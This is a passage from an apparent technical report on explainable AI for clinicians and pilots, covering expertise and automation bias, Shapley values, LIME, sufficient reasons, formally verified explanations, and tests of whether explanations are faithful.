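The closest parallel comes from computer prompts in breast screening. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* describes a reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of how 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without computer support. Among the 44 readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue, support increased detection of 45 relatively easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points, or about 0.7 cancers per reader. Among the six best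 readers, it reduced detection of 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points, or about two cancers per reader.

The size of the best readers' loss is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 3.4 to 25.7 points. The loss may also have little to do with expertise reversal. The computer had detected most of the easy cancers, so the best readers may have been reassured when it didn't prompt them on a difficult one. That would be over-reliance, which less detailed explanations wouldn't fix.

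Experiments with actual explanations provide weaker evidence of reversal. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), 222 physicians saw correct diagnoses, sometimes with marks on the X-ray showing where the problem was. The marks improved accuracy by 5.66% among internal and emergency medicine doctors and by 3.41% among radiologists.

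Only the first improvement was statistically significant, but this doesn't establish that the two groups responded differently. A gain of 3.41% could easily be a slightly smaller version of the same effect, and on the hardest X-ray the marks seemed to help the radiologists substantially too. Because all the advice was correct, anything that persuaded doctors to follow it would have improved their results. The experiment didn't test whether marks on a wrong diagnosis would have misled the less specialized doctors more.

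Dermatologists don't fit the pattern. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 16 magnified images each. They saw the images first with only the AI's diagnosis, and later with explanations that named established warning signs and marked the relevant parts of the skin. Balanced accuracy, which counts performance on melanomas and moles equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

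That is an average gain of less than half an image per dermatologist (0.028 × 16 ≈ 0.45). Performance improved for 34 dermatologists, worsened for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Since everyone saw the explanations second, some of the gain may have come from seeing the images again, although the researchers cite evidence that doctors remember few medical images.

The gain had almost no correlation with years of experience (−0.08). An earlier study by some of the same researchers measured experience by how often dermatologists used the magnifying technique, and found that those who used it more often gained more from explanations. This is the opposite of what we would expect from expertise reversal. The reason may be that a phrase such as "irregular pigment network" is an explanation only to someone who can recognize such a network.

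The evidence supports testing novices and experts separately, but it doesn't justify removing explanations from experts. Novices in the insulin experiment benefited more than the more senior participants, while in dermatology the result depended on how the researchers measured experience.

### Do experts need less explanation?

Experts may need fewer steps, but they still need support. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists at three levels of experience to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms were. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

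| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made little difference to their accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones, but still rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have encouraged everyone to trust the system, but a reliable product used for months would do the same. In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch suggests displaying the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reaches its outputs, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions, though the experiment tested none of these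 remedies.

Experts' skepticism about AI isn't much protection against bad advice either. In the 2021 X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but the supposed source made no significant difference to their accuracy. A developer who hears from specialists that they distrust AI shouldn't conclude that they will catch its mistakes.

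Experts may also examine an image less when an AI finds nothing wrong. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when an AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer, and that they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A better heat map would help little, because an AI that has missed a tumor has no suspicious area to highlight. The radiologist needs the original image and a reason to examine it independently.

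Experts can use the evidence behind the recommendation. Simkute describes weather forecasters who refused to use a computer's summaries because they were "too smooth". The summaries showed the main trends but removed the irregularities that forecasters use to recognize unusual weather. Experts also tend to form an early view, look for something that might contradict it, and choose what to look at next based on what they find. A fixed sequence of reasons can interrupt this process, even if every reason is true.

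Non-specialists may also want evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants could consult the documents an AI had used, and they overwhelmingly called these documents their most useful source, whether or not they also saw an explanation. Those who said they relied less on the AI tended to use the documents more, while those who said they relied on it more tended to use its explanations. This association doesn't establish that reading the documents made people more independent, but it is a good reason not to let an explanation replace the evidence it summarizes.

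Simkute's review of decision research found that experts under time pressure perform better with less information and fewer options. They also tend to overestimate how much they can take in, and may try to use everything on the screen. So the pilot should be able to open the original weather report for Berlin with one tap, but the report shouldn't fill the display during an emergency.

An expert can also become a relative novice in an unfamiliar situation. A captain with 20 years of experience may never have landed at Hanover at night, and an infectious disease specialist may rarely treat patients with a particular immune disorder. Such people may need steps they could normally skip. Simkute suggests rule-based checklists for high-risk situations because they reduce how much an expert has to keep in mind.

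### Fixed, chosen and adaptive detail

Under EASA's objective EXP-13, developers should take the user's expertise into account when setting an explanation's level of detail, but the objective does not specify whether the designer, the user or the software should choose that level.

If the designer sets one level of explanation for all users, trainers can teach a single display, testers can examine it thoroughly, and an investigator will know what the user saw. But the display will suit some users better than others. Specialists who find most of it obvious may stop reading it and miss a line they needed.

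If users choose how much explanation to see, designers don't have to guess what they know. The insulin system has an "Expand explanation" button that opens the ten most important reasons for a dose. But users have to suspect a gap in their knowledge before they click it. The dermatologists' eye movements illustrate this problem. With explanations available, their eyes rested on an average of 22.7 points per case when they disagreed with the AI and 16.7 when they agreed. The clinician in the HIV study who would open an explanation only after disagreeing with the AI described a similar habit. Clinicians who do this won't examine the mistakes they share with the AI.

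Adaptive software estimates what the user knows and changes the explanation accordingly. It could remove steps from the explanation as a junior doctor gains experience, but its estimate can be wrong. Suppose a hospital has 160 experienced doctors and 40 inexperienced ones, and the software classifies 90% of each group correctly. Sixteen experienced doctors will get more steps than they need, which wastes their time. Four inexperienced doctors will get too few, which could lead to a harmful prescription. The software should therefore provide the steps unless it has strong evidence that the doctor can do without them.

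Language models make adaptation easier because they can rewrite an explanation for each reader. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) proposes systems that explain why a recommendation makes sense in the user's own professional terms. A nurse might get a short account of why a dose should change instead of a score such as "kidney function +0.15". The proposal draws on fieldwork with six nursing staff and interviews with six AI experts. These studies are reasonable evidence that such users want a different kind of explanation, but they don't show that adaptive explanations improve decisions.

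Their approach also favors "contextual plausibility" over exhaustive algorithmic detail where appropriate. This is risky if nobody checks the result. A language model that simplifies a sentence for a nurse may drop an exception or add a medical reason that had no effect on the recommended dose. The requirement should allow the model to change the vocabulary, the order and the number of steps, but not the facts. Testers then need to compare every version with the same record of what the system did.

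Adapting explanations to personal traits is harder to justify. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) notes earlier findings that gender and educational background affect which explanations people prefer and how much they trust them, but calls the evidence on these links limited. Even a well-established preference wouldn't show that someone could do without a step in the explanation.

None of the experiments above compared fixed, chosen and adaptive detail directly. For a high-assurance setting, the most cautious design is probably a fixed core for everyone, a starting level that depends on tested expertise, and free access to the rest. For the antibiotic prompt, it might look like this:

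| | Doctor new to treating pneumonia | Infectious disease specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Always displayed | The recommendation, the 6% estimate, the 10% threshold and the notice about missing records | The same |
| Displayed at first | What vancomycin and ceftriaxone cover, and how the estimate leads to the recommendation | Dates and results of past cultures, and the hospital's resistance rate |
| One click away | The cultures and resistance rate | The intermediate steps |

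The notice about missing records belongs in the core explanation because even a skilled clinician can't tell which databases the software searched without being told. The layout should also stay the same during a shift so that clinicians can find information where they expect it, just as pilots need the fuel reading to stay in one place.

### Finding out what the recipient knows

Developers often guess what users know and overestimate it. One developer told Simkute that they assumed most scientists had some knowledge of machine learning, and admitted that this was often wrong. Job titles are not much more reliable as a guide to expertise. An emergency physician has less training in reading X-rays than a radiologist, but the legal definition of a health professional doesn't distinguish between them.

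The assessment should therefore be specific to the task. For domain expertise, it should cover how often someone does the task as well as how many years they have been qualified. The dermatology studies found different results with these two measures, and a doctor who qualified 15 years ago may have treated few cases of pneumonia recently.

Users' self-confidence is a useful but unreliable guide to how much explanation they need. Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, asked 4,302 people online to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Explanations helped more when participants had little confidence in their own judgement, so a person who asks for more detail should get it. But the senior clinicians in the insulin experiment became more confident without becoming noticeably more accurate, so confidence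 isn't a good reason to remove steps.

A short test with realistic cases is better, provided that enough of the recommendations are wrong. Two wrong recommendations are too few to show who always follows bad advice. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, 28% of the radiologists went wrong on both bad suggestions, but if every radiologist had a 50% chance of going wrong each time, 25% would do so twice by chance. With 12 wrong suggestions, as in the mammography experiment, the chance of such a radiologist going wrong every time falls to about 0.02% (0.5¹²).

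AI expertise needs a separate test. The robot experiment combined a knowledge test with questions about programming, AI and previous courses. This is more reliable than asking people whether they understand AI. A doctor might be asked what a 6% estimate means for 100 similar patients, and when it might be wrong.

To assess a pilot's familiarity with the diversion software, an airline can check how many times the pilot has used the current version and ask the pilot what the software's score leaves out. A pilot who answers "traffic" knows the system's most important limitation. The airline should still put the pilot through a simulated diversion, because a warning wasn't enough for most of the recommendations-only group in the Hamburg scenario.

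These assessments go out of date at different rates. A major update can immediately make a pilot's knowledge of the system obsolete without affecting their flying, while a doctor returning from two years of research may know the software well but be out of practice with patients. If the system can't identify the reader, as when several doctors share a login on a night shift, it should first show the explanation meant for the least experienced person allowed to act on the recommendation.

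## Deriving the explanation from the recommendation's inputs

Once a developer knows who will read an explanation, they still need a method for producing its content. Several methods can derive a reason from one patient's inputs, and they can disagree even when each is correct. This is easiest to see in a model small enough to work out by hand.

Suppose a hospital's software uses three facts about a patient, each recorded as 1 for yes or 0 for no:

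- **E:** earlier antibiotic exposure
- **H:** a recent hospital stay
- **S:** severe symptoms

It recommends a broader antibiotic if

E or (H and S)

so earlier exposure is enough on its own, while a hospital stay counts only in combination with severe symptoms. This is an invented rule, and a real model would use many more inputs. The patient has severe symptoms and a recent hospital stay but no earlier exposure (E = 0, H = 1, S = 1). The software therefore recommends the broader drug. Call that output 1, and a standard drug 0.

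### Sharing out the credit

A feature attribution gives each input a number that measures its contribution to the output. The best-known kind uses Shapley values, which come from a game-theory method for dividing a payout among cooperating players. Here the players are the inputs, and the payout is the difference between the model's output for this patient and its average output.

The average output depends on what other patients are like. If the three inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average is 5/8, because five of the eight possible combinations lead to the broader drug. This patient's output is 1, which leaves a difference of 3/8 to divide among the three inputs.

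Now imagine learning the patient's facts one at a time, and averaging over whatever is still unknown:

| Facts known so far | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 5/8 |
| E = 0 | 1/4 |
| H = 1 | 3/4 |
| S = 1 | 3/4 |
| E = 0 and H = 1 | 1/2 |
| E = 0 and S = 1 | 1/2 |
| H = 1 and S = 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 |

An input's credit is the change in this average when we learn its value. The credit depends on the order in which we learn the facts, so the Shapley value is the mean over all six orders:

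| Order | E | H | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, H, S | −3/8 | +1/4 | +1/2 |
| E, S, H | −3/8 | +1/2 | +1/4 |
| H, E, S | −1/4 | +1/8 | +1/2 |
| H, S, E | 0 | +1/8 | +1/4 |
| S, E, H | −1/4 | +1/2 | +1/8 |
| S, H, E | 0 | +1/4 | +1/8 |
| **Mean** | **−5/24** | **+7/24** | **+7/24** |

The three values add up to 9/24, which is the 3/8 we had to share out. For a model with n inputs, the general formula is

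φᵢ = Σ [ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(A and i) − v(A) ]

The sum covers every set A of inputs that doesn't contain i, and v(A) is the average output when the inputs in A have the patient's values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in A come before i.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to machine-learning models and is the method the clinicians in Pavia preferred. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among attributions that add up in this way, only one has a certain set of desirable properties. This is a good argument for Shapley values if the recipient needs a sum of contributions.

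The −5/24 for E shows why it may not be. With H and S fixed at 1, the software recommends the broader drug whether E is 0 or 1, so E can't change the result. Its negative score comes entirely from the orders in which we learn E before H or S. Someone who doesn't yet know about the hospital stay should think the broader drug less likely after learning that the patient has had no earlier antibiotics. So the score correctly describes how the patient differs from the average, but a doctor could easily misread it as meaning that earlier antibiotics would have changed this recommendation.

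The scores also depend on the comparison group. If 80% of the hospital's patients had earlier exposure, and nothing else changed, E would get −0.33, while H and S would get about 0.24 each. E would then have the largest score in absolute value, even though it is the one input that can't change this patient's recommendation. A developer who displays Shapley values should state which patients the average covers.

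Exact values also take a lot of computing, because the number of possible sets of known facts doubles with each input, from eight for three inputs to more than a billion for 30. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast for every model. It also notes that SHAP's general-purpose approximations assume independent inputs and a linear model. Neither assumption is safe in a hospital. For example, a recent stay and recent antibiotic use are not independent inputs, because patients may have received the antibiotics during the stay.

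For a neural network, the gradient is an attribution that takes less computation. It measures how steeply the output rises or falls as each input changes slightly. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* uses gradients to explain an agent that steered a simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. At each step, it charts how sensitive the score of the agent's highest-scoring turn was to each input. When the aircraft was close to the zone, the score was most sensitive to the zone's coordinates. But the zone never moved in the simulation, so the gradient describes a reaction to a change the agent had never experienced. A steep gradient also doesn't mean that the agent nearly chose another turn, because the scores of the other turns may rise or fall by the same amount.

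### Imitating the model near one patient

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes LIME as explaining a prediction with a simple model that approximates the original one around a single case, such as one patient. LIME makes altered copies of the patient's data, runs the original model on each copy, and gives more weight to the copies most like the patient. It then fits a weighted linear formula to the results and presents the coefficients as the explanation. The developer only needs to run the original model and doesn't need access to its internals.

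For the antibiotic software, we can use all eight possible patients as the copies. If they all have equal weight, the best-fitting formula is

0.75E + 0.25H + 0.25S

which makes earlier exposure look three times as important as either of the other facts. It also gives this patient a score of 0.5, although the software's actual output is 1.

Now suppose that each fact that differs from the patient's divides a copy's weight by four. The coefficients become 0.36 for E and 0.64 for H and S, so the order of importance reverses. As the weighting narrows further, the coefficient for E approaches 0 and the other two approach 1. Only the definition of "near" has changed, not the patient or the software. A developer who uses LIME should therefore try several weightings and be suspicious of any ranking that changes with the weighting.

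Kernel SHAP adapts LIME's linear fit to estimate Shapley values. But ordinary LIME doesn't guarantee that the contributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, as *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) points out.

### What was enough, and what would have changed the advice

A doctor who wants to know which facts settled the recommendation needs a sufficient reason. This is a set of the patient's values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are, and from which we can't remove any value without losing the guarantee. In the notation of *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* (2022), simplified a little, X is a sufficient reason for a patient with values v if

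for every possible patient x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X, then f(x) = f(v)

and no smaller set inside X has this property. Computer scientists also use the names "abductive explanation" and "PI-explanation" for the same idea, according to *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021).

For this patient, the only sufficient reason is {H, S}. With a hospital stay and severe symptoms, the output is 1 for either value of E. Neither factor is enough alone, or together with E = 0, because a patient with only that factor gets the standard drug.

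A patient can have more than one sufficient reason. If this patient had also had earlier antibiotics, both {E} and {H, S} would be sufficient. {E} is shorter, but a doctor who saw only {E} and then found that the antibiotic record was a mistake might wrongly expect the advice to change. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any input would make it insufficient, and trying to remove each input once is enough to confirm this, according to *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022). Finding the shortest sufficient set belongs to a harder class of problems, as *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) explains.

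The counterfactual explanations for this patient are just as short. Changing either H or S to 0 would have led to the standard drug, while changing E would have made no difference. A counterfactual change must break every sufficient reason for the advice, so for the patient with all three facts, the smallest such change is to E and either H or S.

A counterfactual describes how the model behaves, and it can be wrong as a claim about the patient's health. *CardioMeta* (2026), a paper on predicting diabetes and heart disease, warns against interpreting counterfactuals derived from observational data as causal. Changing S from 1 to 0 in the record reverses the antibiotic advice, but giving the patient painkillers until the symptoms feel mild doesn't make a resistant infection less likely. The explanation should be worded "if the patient's symptoms had not been severe, the software would have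 recommended a standard drug", without suggesting that anyone change the symptoms.

Sufficient reasons are also the basis of the strongest criticism of Shapley values. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls an input irrelevant if it belongs to no sufficient reason, which is true of E for this patient. It proves that, for models with any number of yes/no inputs, irrelevant inputs can get larger Shapley values than relevant ones, and argues that this can make people look for the cause in the wrong place. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) checks every possible rule with four yes/no inputs for this and related problems, such as a relevant input with a Shapley value of zero. The proof is correct, but "refutation" is too strong unless the reader wants to know what settled the output. An auditor who wants to know how earlier exposure affects recommendations across the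 hospital needs an explanation that includes E.

### Past cases and readable rules

An example-based explanation shows the recipient similar past cases. For this patient, the software might find 40 earlier patients with the same three values and report how many had a resistant infection. It might also illustrate the counterfactual for S with a real patient who had a hospital stay but milder symptoms and got the standard drug.

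The outcomes of past cases are evidence about whether the recommendation is good, and none of the methods above provide such evidence. But unless the model works by comparing cases, the 40 patients' cases didn't produce the output, so they justify the recommendation more than they explain how the software reached it.

Close matches also become rare as the number of inputs grows. With three yes/no inputs, one patient in eight matches exactly. With 20 independent ones, about one in a million does, so even the 199,903 patients behind the real antibiotic prompt would probably include no exact match. The software must then decide which differences to ignore. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) tried explaining image classifications by comparison with a stored image in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*. This took almost no time, but the images differed by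 an average of 214 pixels for handwritten digits and 783 for traffic signs. A doctor could also face too many differences if a past patient differs from the current one in age, kidney function and ten other ways.

If the model is simple enough to read, the developer can copy the reason directly from it. Suppose the antibiotic software is a decision tree that checks earlier exposure first, then the hospital stay, then the symptoms. The patient's path is "no earlier exposure, recent stay, severe symptoms, so broader drug". This is exactly what the software did, but it includes the exposure check, which wasn't needed. A tree that checked the stay and the symptoms first would give each patient the same advice as the original tree, but this patient's path wouldn't mention earlier exposure. A developer can reduce the path to a sufficient reason before showing it to a doctor, and keep the full path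 in the log.

### Choosing an answer by its question

All of these answers are correct for the same patient, so the developer has to choose by what the recipient wants to know:

| Answer | Question | Who would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values: H and S +7/24, E −5/24 | How do these facts move the output away from the average? | A developer or auditor looking for patterns across many patients |
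| LIME coefficients | How does the output vary among similar patients? | A developer who can run the model but not open it |
| Sufficient reason: {H, S} | Which facts guarantee this advice? | A doctor deciding what to check at the bedside |
| Counterfactual: change H or S | What would have reversed the advice? | A patient who wants to correct a record, or a customer contesting a refusal |
| Similar past cases | What happened to patients like this one? | An experienced doctor with cases of their own to compare |
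| Path through the tree | What steps did the software follow? | An investigator reconstructing the output |

For a doctor with one minute, the sufficient reason and the counterfactual work well together. An explanation such as "Recent hospital stay and severe symptoms; without either, a standard drug" takes a few seconds to read and directs attention to the two facts that matter. A bar chart of Shapley values would take longer to read and draw attention to E.

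### Sufficient reasons for neural networks

Anyone can find the sufficient reason for the antibiotic software's recommendation by listing eight patients. A neural network that reads images has too many possible inputs to list, so most explanation methods test a sample. Anchors, for example, looks for a set of inputs that almost always preserves the output when the others vary at random. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) used mathematical proof to check Anchors' explanations. Only 25% of the explanations for handwritten digits were sufficient, compared with 17% for traffic signs and 3% for photographs of everyday objects.

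Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, use a verifier instead. This is a program that tries to prove that a network's output stays the same over a whole range of inputs, or else finds an exception. VeriX goes through the inputs one at a time and asks the verifier whether each can vary along with those it has already set free. For the antibiotic patient, it would work like this:

1. Let E vary and hold H and S at 1. The output is always 1, so E can stay free.
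2. Let H vary as well. If E and H are both 0, the output changes, so H belongs in the explanation.
3. Hold H at 1 again, and let S vary along with E. If both are 0, the output changes, so S belongs too.

The result is {H, S}. Each exception the verifier finds is also a counterfactual, so the method produces one for every input in the explanation without extra computation.

The order in which VeriX tests the inputs can change the explanation. For the patient with all three facts, starting with E gives {H, S}, while starting with H and S gives {E}. VeriX therefore starts with the inputs that seem to affect the output least, which usually produces a shorter explanation. It also can't test each input separately and then free all those that pass, because with all three facts present, either E or H can vary alone, but if both become 0 the patient gets the standard drug.

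For images, VeriX limits how far the free pixels can change. In the version that applies the limit to each pixel separately, the guarantee is

if the pixels in the explanation stay the same and every other pixel changes by at most ε, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

For a network that assigns labels, δ is 0, so the label can't change. For a network that estimates a quantity, δ is the largest error the developer will tolerate.

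Wu and colleagues applied this to a network that helps an aircraft taxi. A camera on the right wing photographs the taxiway, and software crops the picture and shrinks it to 27 by 54 gray pixels. The network uses this image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centerline, so that a controller can correct its position. The estimates were within about 20 centimeters of the true distance in the paper's six examples.

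With ε at 5%, the explanations mostly marked the centerline and the more distant edge line. They also marked an area of bare tarmac at the bottom of the picture, which a person might have dismissed as background. The researchers interpret this to mean that the network has to register where the centerline is absent as well as where it is present. An engineer could use explanations like these to check that the network isn't relying on something that happens to be near the taxiway, such as a parked vehicle.

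### What the guarantee covers

The VeriX guarantee covers changes to the pixels outside the explanation only if those inside it stay exactly the same. It therefore doesn't support the VeriX paper's suggestion that modest changes, such as brightness changes from different weather, won't compromise taxiing. A cloud also darkens the centerline, which is inside the explanation. To cover a cloud, the developer would need a proof that lets every pixel change.

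The guarantee also depends heavily on ε. With ε at 1%, the output for one picture of a handwritten zero was so stable that every pixel was irrelevant and the explanation was empty. Larger values of ε gave larger explanations. An ε of 5% makes sense for the brightness of a pixel and perhaps for blood pressure, but not for a yes/no input such as whether a patient had a hospital stay, for which the verifier has to consider both values.

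Most importantly, a sufficient reason guarantees that the output stays the same but not that it is correct, so VeriX's explanations of wrong answers are as rigorous as its explanations of right ones.

### What it costs

The main drawback is speed. VeriX took an average of 175 seconds to explain a handwritten digit and 854 seconds for a traffic sign, compared with 13 and 26 seconds for Anchors. Later researchers have found several ways to make VeriX faster.

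*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeriX+, which tests inputs in batches and splits a batch only when it fails. Bassan and colleagues first merge neurons that behave alike to get a smaller network with known error limits. Any set of inputs that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original, and they restore neurons only where the smaller network's result is inconclusive. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration that includes Airbus, calculates cautious limits on how much a whole batch of inputs could change the output, and frees the batch if the limits are low enough. The resulting explanation is always sufficient but may include unnecessary inputs.

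A verifier often runs out of time before it finds either a proof or an exception for an input. Older methods include such inputs in the explanation as if they mattered, while *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) labels them "unknown". In its example of a nine-input network trained on breast cancer data, the older approach gives three inputs, two of which are included only because the verifier timed out. The new approach gives three inputs with a proven exception and one unknown. This explanation is longer, but a doctor can see which parts of it are proven.

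| Method | Task | Time per explanation | Time for the method it was compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX+ | Digits | 42 seconds | 439 seconds |
| Bassan and colleagues | Traffic signs | 2.8 hours | 6.5 hours |
| FAME | Traffic signs | 7 seconds | 185 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues | Digits, larger network | 10 minutes | 45 minutes |

The rows come from different networks and computers, so times can be compared only within a row. None of these networks is large by current standards. On a small version of a common image-recognition design, exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME produced an explanation in about 32 minutes per picture, but it could free only 476 of the 1,024 pixels, so the explanation still included more than half of the picture.

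Explanations are often easier to derive from medical records, because these contain dozens of inputs instead of thousands. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that VeriX failed on most image tasks with networks of 200 neurons per layer but performed well on medical datasets. The paper's own method produces much richer explanations, but they are logical formulas that can take up hundreds of megabytes each, too long for any doctor to read. Developers can also choose a network that is easier to verify. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) works with networks that add up contributions from single inputs and small groups of inputs, so the verifier can analyze each part separately and combine the results.

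Most of these methods are too slow for a pilot with 20 seconds. They suit engineers checking a network before approval and investigators who have weeks better. The diversion software needs none of them, because simple arithmetic gives exact answers immediately.

### Adding what the inputs leave out

The explanations so far have taken the patient's values as given, but a doctor also needs to know where those values came from. The hospital stay might come from the admissions system, and the severity of symptoms from a note a colleague wrote an hour ago. If the screen has room for only two sources, it should show those for H and S, because an error in either value would reverse the advice.

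Missing inputs need more care, because software often records them as "no". Suppose nobody knows whether the patient has had earlier antibiotics. If H and S are both 1, this doesn't matter, because {H, S} guarantees the recommendation. But if the symptoms were mild, E alone would determine the recommendation, and software that treated the missing value as 0 would recommend the standard drug without warning. It should instead display "earlier antibiotics unknown; if yes, a broader drug". A developer can generate this notice automatically by running the model with each possible value of the missing input and comparing the outputs.

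The rule outputs only 1 or 0, so a confidence figure has to come from data on past patients, separately from the reasons. Suppose 30 of 200 earlier patients with the same three values had a resistant infection, and the hospital considers a broader drug worthwhile above 10%. The estimate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 21%. The whole interval is above 10%, so the recommendation looks sound. If the same 15% came from 3 patients out of 20, the interval would run from about 5% to 36%, which includes values below 10%, and the doctor should know that the evidence is limited.

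When a model produces its own probabilities, the developer must also check that they are calibrated, meaning that among patients with an estimate of 15%, about 15% have the infection. *CardioMeta* explains that this matters because clinical decisions depend on the probabilities themselves, not only on which patient ranks higher.

A large verified explanation can also be a sign that the answer is wrong. In one of Wu, Li and colleagues' digit networks, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct answers and 399 for incorrect ones. A classifier that used both the explanation's size and the network's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with 82% accuracy. But half the answers in that test were wrong. If only 5% were wrong, and the classifier were equally accurate on right and wrong answers, about four in five of its warnings would be false alarms. The classifier could still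 help decide which cases a second person should review.

Finally, a recipient may want to know why the system rejected a particular alternative. For the diversion software, the developer can subtract Berlin's score from Hanover's term by term. Suppose Hanover leads by 4 points, with +5 from the runway, +2 from the weather and −3 from fuel. If a dry runway erased Berlin's 5-point disadvantage, Berlin would win by 1. Even if perfect weather erased its 2-point disadvantage, Hanover would still win by 2. The pilot can use the counterfactual about the runway to decide whether to ask for a new runway report, and the "even if" statement to decide that a new weather report isn't worth the time.

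For neural networks, Wang and colleagues verify "even if" statements against one alternative that the user names. Their example is a stop sign. The label most easily confused with it might be "no passing", but confusing it with a 60 km/h limit would be far more dangerous. Their system, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the dangerous label, then finds the longest run from the top of that ranking that can all change by ε while

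lowest possible score for "stop" > highest possible score for "60 km/h"

ViTaX took 47 seconds per traffic sign, compared with 1,536 for VeriX. Their explanations are easy to confuse because both highlight pixels, but VeriX fixes the highlighted pixels and lets the others change, while ViTaX does the reverse. ViTaX's guarantee covers only the alternative the user named, so someone has to know in advance which mistake would be dangerous.

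For the antibiotic patient, the finished explanation might be:

> The software recommends a broader antibiotic because the patient had a recent hospital stay (admissions record, 12 November) and has severe symptoms (ward note, 14:10). Without either, it would recommend a standard drug. This hospital has no record of earlier antibiotics. Other hospitals' records were not checked, but this would not change the advice. Of 200 similar patients, 30 had a resistant infection.

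If a doctor discovers that the admission on 12 November belonged to another patient with the same name, the doctor can see at once that the software should have recommended a standard drug.

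## Checking that the explanation is true of the system

The doctor can rely on the conclusion about the mistaken admission only if the software would have recommended a standard drug without that admission. Anyone can check this for a rule with three yes/no inputs by running it again. For a neural network, there is usually no correct explanation to compare with, so an assessor has to look for signs that the explanation given is false.

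The checks below are in the order an assessor would run them, because a tool that fails an early check is rarely worth testing further. Passing them all makes an explanation more credible but doesn't prove that it is true of the system.

### Repeat the explanation on the same case

The assessor starts by generating an explanation of the same recommendation 20 times. LIME and Kernel SHAP run the model on a random sample of altered inputs, so a sample that is too small gives different reasons each time. A doctor might open the explanation twice and see the hospital stay listed first one time and the symptoms listed first the next.

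The Shapley values for the antibiotic patient were averages over six orders of learning the facts. A tool that used one random order would rank the stay above the symptoms half the time and below them the other half, although their true values are equal. With 100 random orders, the score for earlier exposure would usually fall within 0.03 of its true value, −0.21. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) increased the number of samples until adding more barely changed the explanation, or used far more than earlier work recommended.

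A tool can give the same explanation on every run and still be wrong about how the system reached its recommendation. For example, a developer can fix the random seed so that the tool draws the same poor sample each time. The assessor should therefore vary the seed between runs.

### Make a small change that leaves the output alone

Next, the assessor changes the patient's temperature by a tenth of a degree, or brightens a scan by an amount too small to see. If the risk estimate stays at 6%, the reasons should stay about the same. If the main reason changes from past culture results to the patient's age, the doctor can't rely on either explanation.

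But similar inputs can produce the same output for different reasons. A decision tree that splits at 38.0°C sends patients at 37.9°C and 38.1°C down different paths, even if both paths end at ceftriaxone. The explanations should then differ, and an assessor who required them to stay the same would reject a faithful explanation. Yes/no inputs are a particular problem because they can't change by a small amount. If earlier exposure is added to the antibiotic patient's record, the advice stays the same but gains a second sufficient reason.

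### Delete or alter the inputs that supposedly mattered

If the hospital stay and severe symptoms produced the advice, removing them should change it. For a model with many inputs, the assessor deletes them one at a time, starting with the one ranked most important, and records how far the output falls each time. The average fall is called the area over the perturbation curve, and a larger area suggests a more faithful ranking. The assessor should also delete the same number of inputs at random, because a fragile model's output may change no matter which inputs are missing. An explanation fails if deleting its top-ranked inputs affects the output no more than deleting random ones.

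Deleting part of an input can produce one unlike any in the training data. A gray square over one lung removes a suspicious shadow, but no X-ray in the training data had a gray square on it, so the output may change because of the square rather than the missing shadow. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) added random noise to each value in criminal defendants' records, as LIME does. This can turn two previous crimes into 1.3. When they plotted the altered records with the real ones, the two sets were clearly different.

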